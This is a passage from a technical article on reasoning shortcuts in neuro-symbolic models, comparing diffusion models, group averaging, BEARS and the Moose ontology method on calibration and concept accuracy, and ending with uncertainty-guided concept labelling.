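Van Krieken and colleagues introduced neuro-symbolic diffusion models in a separate 2025 paper. These models start with all concepts hidden and reveal a few at a time, so each prediction can depend on the concepts already revealed. For XOR, a single network can represent the mixture by revealing the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then setting the second to match the label.

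Training does not always succeed. In Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's implementation, the diffusion model reached an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060 on their XOR task after 100 passes through the training data, but 2 of the 20 runs never learned the labels. After 5 passes, 12 runs had not learned the labels, and their bits were well calibrated only because they gave both values of each bit a probability of about 1/2. A low ECE is therefore informative only alongside label accuracy.

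### Averaging over the symmetries of the rules

If the rules already determine which concept vectors are interchangeable, a designer may not need to train a model to spread its probability. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf start from the group $G$ of invertible relabellings that never change the label. The *orbit* of a concept vector is the set of vectors that these relabellings can turn it into, and they identify confusion sets with orbits. Their method takes one trained network and averages its prediction over the group:

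$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{h \in G} p(h^{-1} \cdot c \mid x)$$

Here $h^{-1} \cdot c$ is the vector that the relabelling $h$ turns into $c$. The label probabilities stay the same because each relabelling moves probability only within a label class. The result is uniform within each orbit.

The driving task has six invertible label-preserving maps, which rearrange the three "stop" vectors. If a network outputs (1,0) with certainty for a lone pedestrian, averaging over these maps gives each "stop" vector a probability of 1/3. Every other "stop" prediction averages to the same result, so an accurate stop-or-go classifier that had learned no concepts could produce this output too. If the network had only swapped pedestrians and red lights, a few annotated images would be enough to correct it, but not after averaging, which makes the two indistinguishable. An engineer should therefore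 keep the original predictions as well.

#### Shortcuts that merge concepts

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf describe all label-preserving relabellings as invertible, but 21 of the 27 maps in the driving task merge at least two scenes and so cannot be inverted. The orbits in this task still equal the confusion sets of all 27 maps, because the six invertible maps can already turn any "stop" vector into any other.

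Omitting remappings that merge concepts can matter when the extractor is restricted. In MNIST-Half, both shortcuts merge digits, and the only invertible relabelling of the digits that preserves all four sums is the identity. Averaging over the group therefore changes nothing and leaves a model with either shortcut overconfident. The designer could instead average over rearrangements of complete digit pairs with the same sum, but this would divide the probability for 0 + 1 equally between (0,1) and (1,0), even though a shared extractor identifies both digits.

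#### A comparison on digits

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested their method on single images of the digits 0 to 5. The digit 0 had label 0, the digits 1 and 2 had label 1, and the digits 3, 4 and 5 had label 2, so only the 0 was identifiable. They implemented the competing methods themselves, including a slightly modified version of BEARS. The table gives the ECE on the five ambiguous digits.

| Method | Networks | Passes through the data | Label accuracy | ECE, ambiguous digits |
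|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
| Averaging over the group | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
| Uniform loss | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 0.054 |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 0.049 |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 0.021 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 99.7% | 0.102 |

Averaging over the group had the lowest error, but this method was given the correct group and imposes the uniform answer directly, whereas BEARS and the diffusion model had to learn that answer. The comparison therefore shows that knowing the symmetry helps, but does not test whether a method can discover it.

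Using a wrong group can make predictions appear better calibrated. When the researchers treated 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2, the ECE on the ambiguous digits fell to 0.009, but label accuracy dropped to 83.5%. Label accuracy would not reveal the opposite mistake of using too small a group, because the predicted labels would stay correct while predictions for some digits remained overconfident.

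### A test with an ontology

Researchers have mostly studied these methods with small sets of handwritten rules. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) applies them to *ontologies*, formal descriptions of classes and how they relate, such as which toppings belong on which pizza. Its method translates the ontology into a circuit that computes label probabilities, much as DeepProbLog does for its rules.

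One test used computer-generated pizza images, labeled in training only with a general property, such as whether the pizza was non-vegetarian. Three of the four kinds of pizza were non-vegetarian, so this label could not distinguish those three. The table gives averages over five runs, and the accuracy counts each hidden concept separately.

| Method | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|
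| Moose alone | 84.5% | 0.155 |
| With BEARS | 87.9% | 0.123 |
| With a diffusion model, sampled gradients | 78.5% | 0.026 |
| With a diffusion model, exact gradients | 84.7% | 0.153 |

BEARS had the highest accuracy, and one version of the diffusion model had by far the lowest ECE. The two versions differed in how they estimated the gradient during training, and the one with exact gradients was hardly better calibrated than Moose alone. Again, being able to represent a mixture did not ensure that a model learned one.

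The methods also lowered accuracy where, according to Mashkova and colleagues, the rules left no shortcut. In one such digit task, Moose reached 96.1% accuracy alone, 89.2% with BEARS and at most 62.7% with a diffusion model. These experiments do not show that the approach works for large medical or biological ontologies, because they all involved at most two objects at a time, and compiling the circuit became about 40 times slower at four objects.

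### From a warning to a choice of labels

Suppose engineers install a driving extractor trained with the uniform target in the ambulance that should stop only for pedestrians. On every "stop" image, the extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 2/3. If the engineers make the ambulance stop whenever that probability exceeds 5%, it no longer drives at pedestrians, but it also waits at every red light. It still cannot tell a pedestrian from a red light, because the model has received no additional information about the concepts.

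Concept labels can supply that information, and the model's uncertainty shows which photographs to label. With the earlier rates, 63% of the photographs show an empty road, where the model is already certain. Only 3% show both a red light and a pedestrian, so an engineer who picked photographs at random would label about 33 on average to find one. If the engineer instead repeatedly labels the photograph with the most uncertain concepts and retrains the model, three photographs can be enough, one for each "stop" scene. This assumes that labeling one photograph corrects the model's concept predictions for every photograph with the same concepts.

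Marconato and colleagues tested this strategy on images of coloured shapes. They first trained DeepProbLog with concept labels for ten red squares, then requested labels for the objects with the most uncertain concepts. With BEARS, concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 requests. Without BEARS, choosing by uncertainty worked no better than choosing at random, and both levelled off at around 75%, because the uncertainty of a confidently wrong model doesn't show which labels would correct it. The extractor processed one object at a time, so each label could improve its predictions for similar objects in every image. A network that processes a whole dashcam image at once may need more labels.
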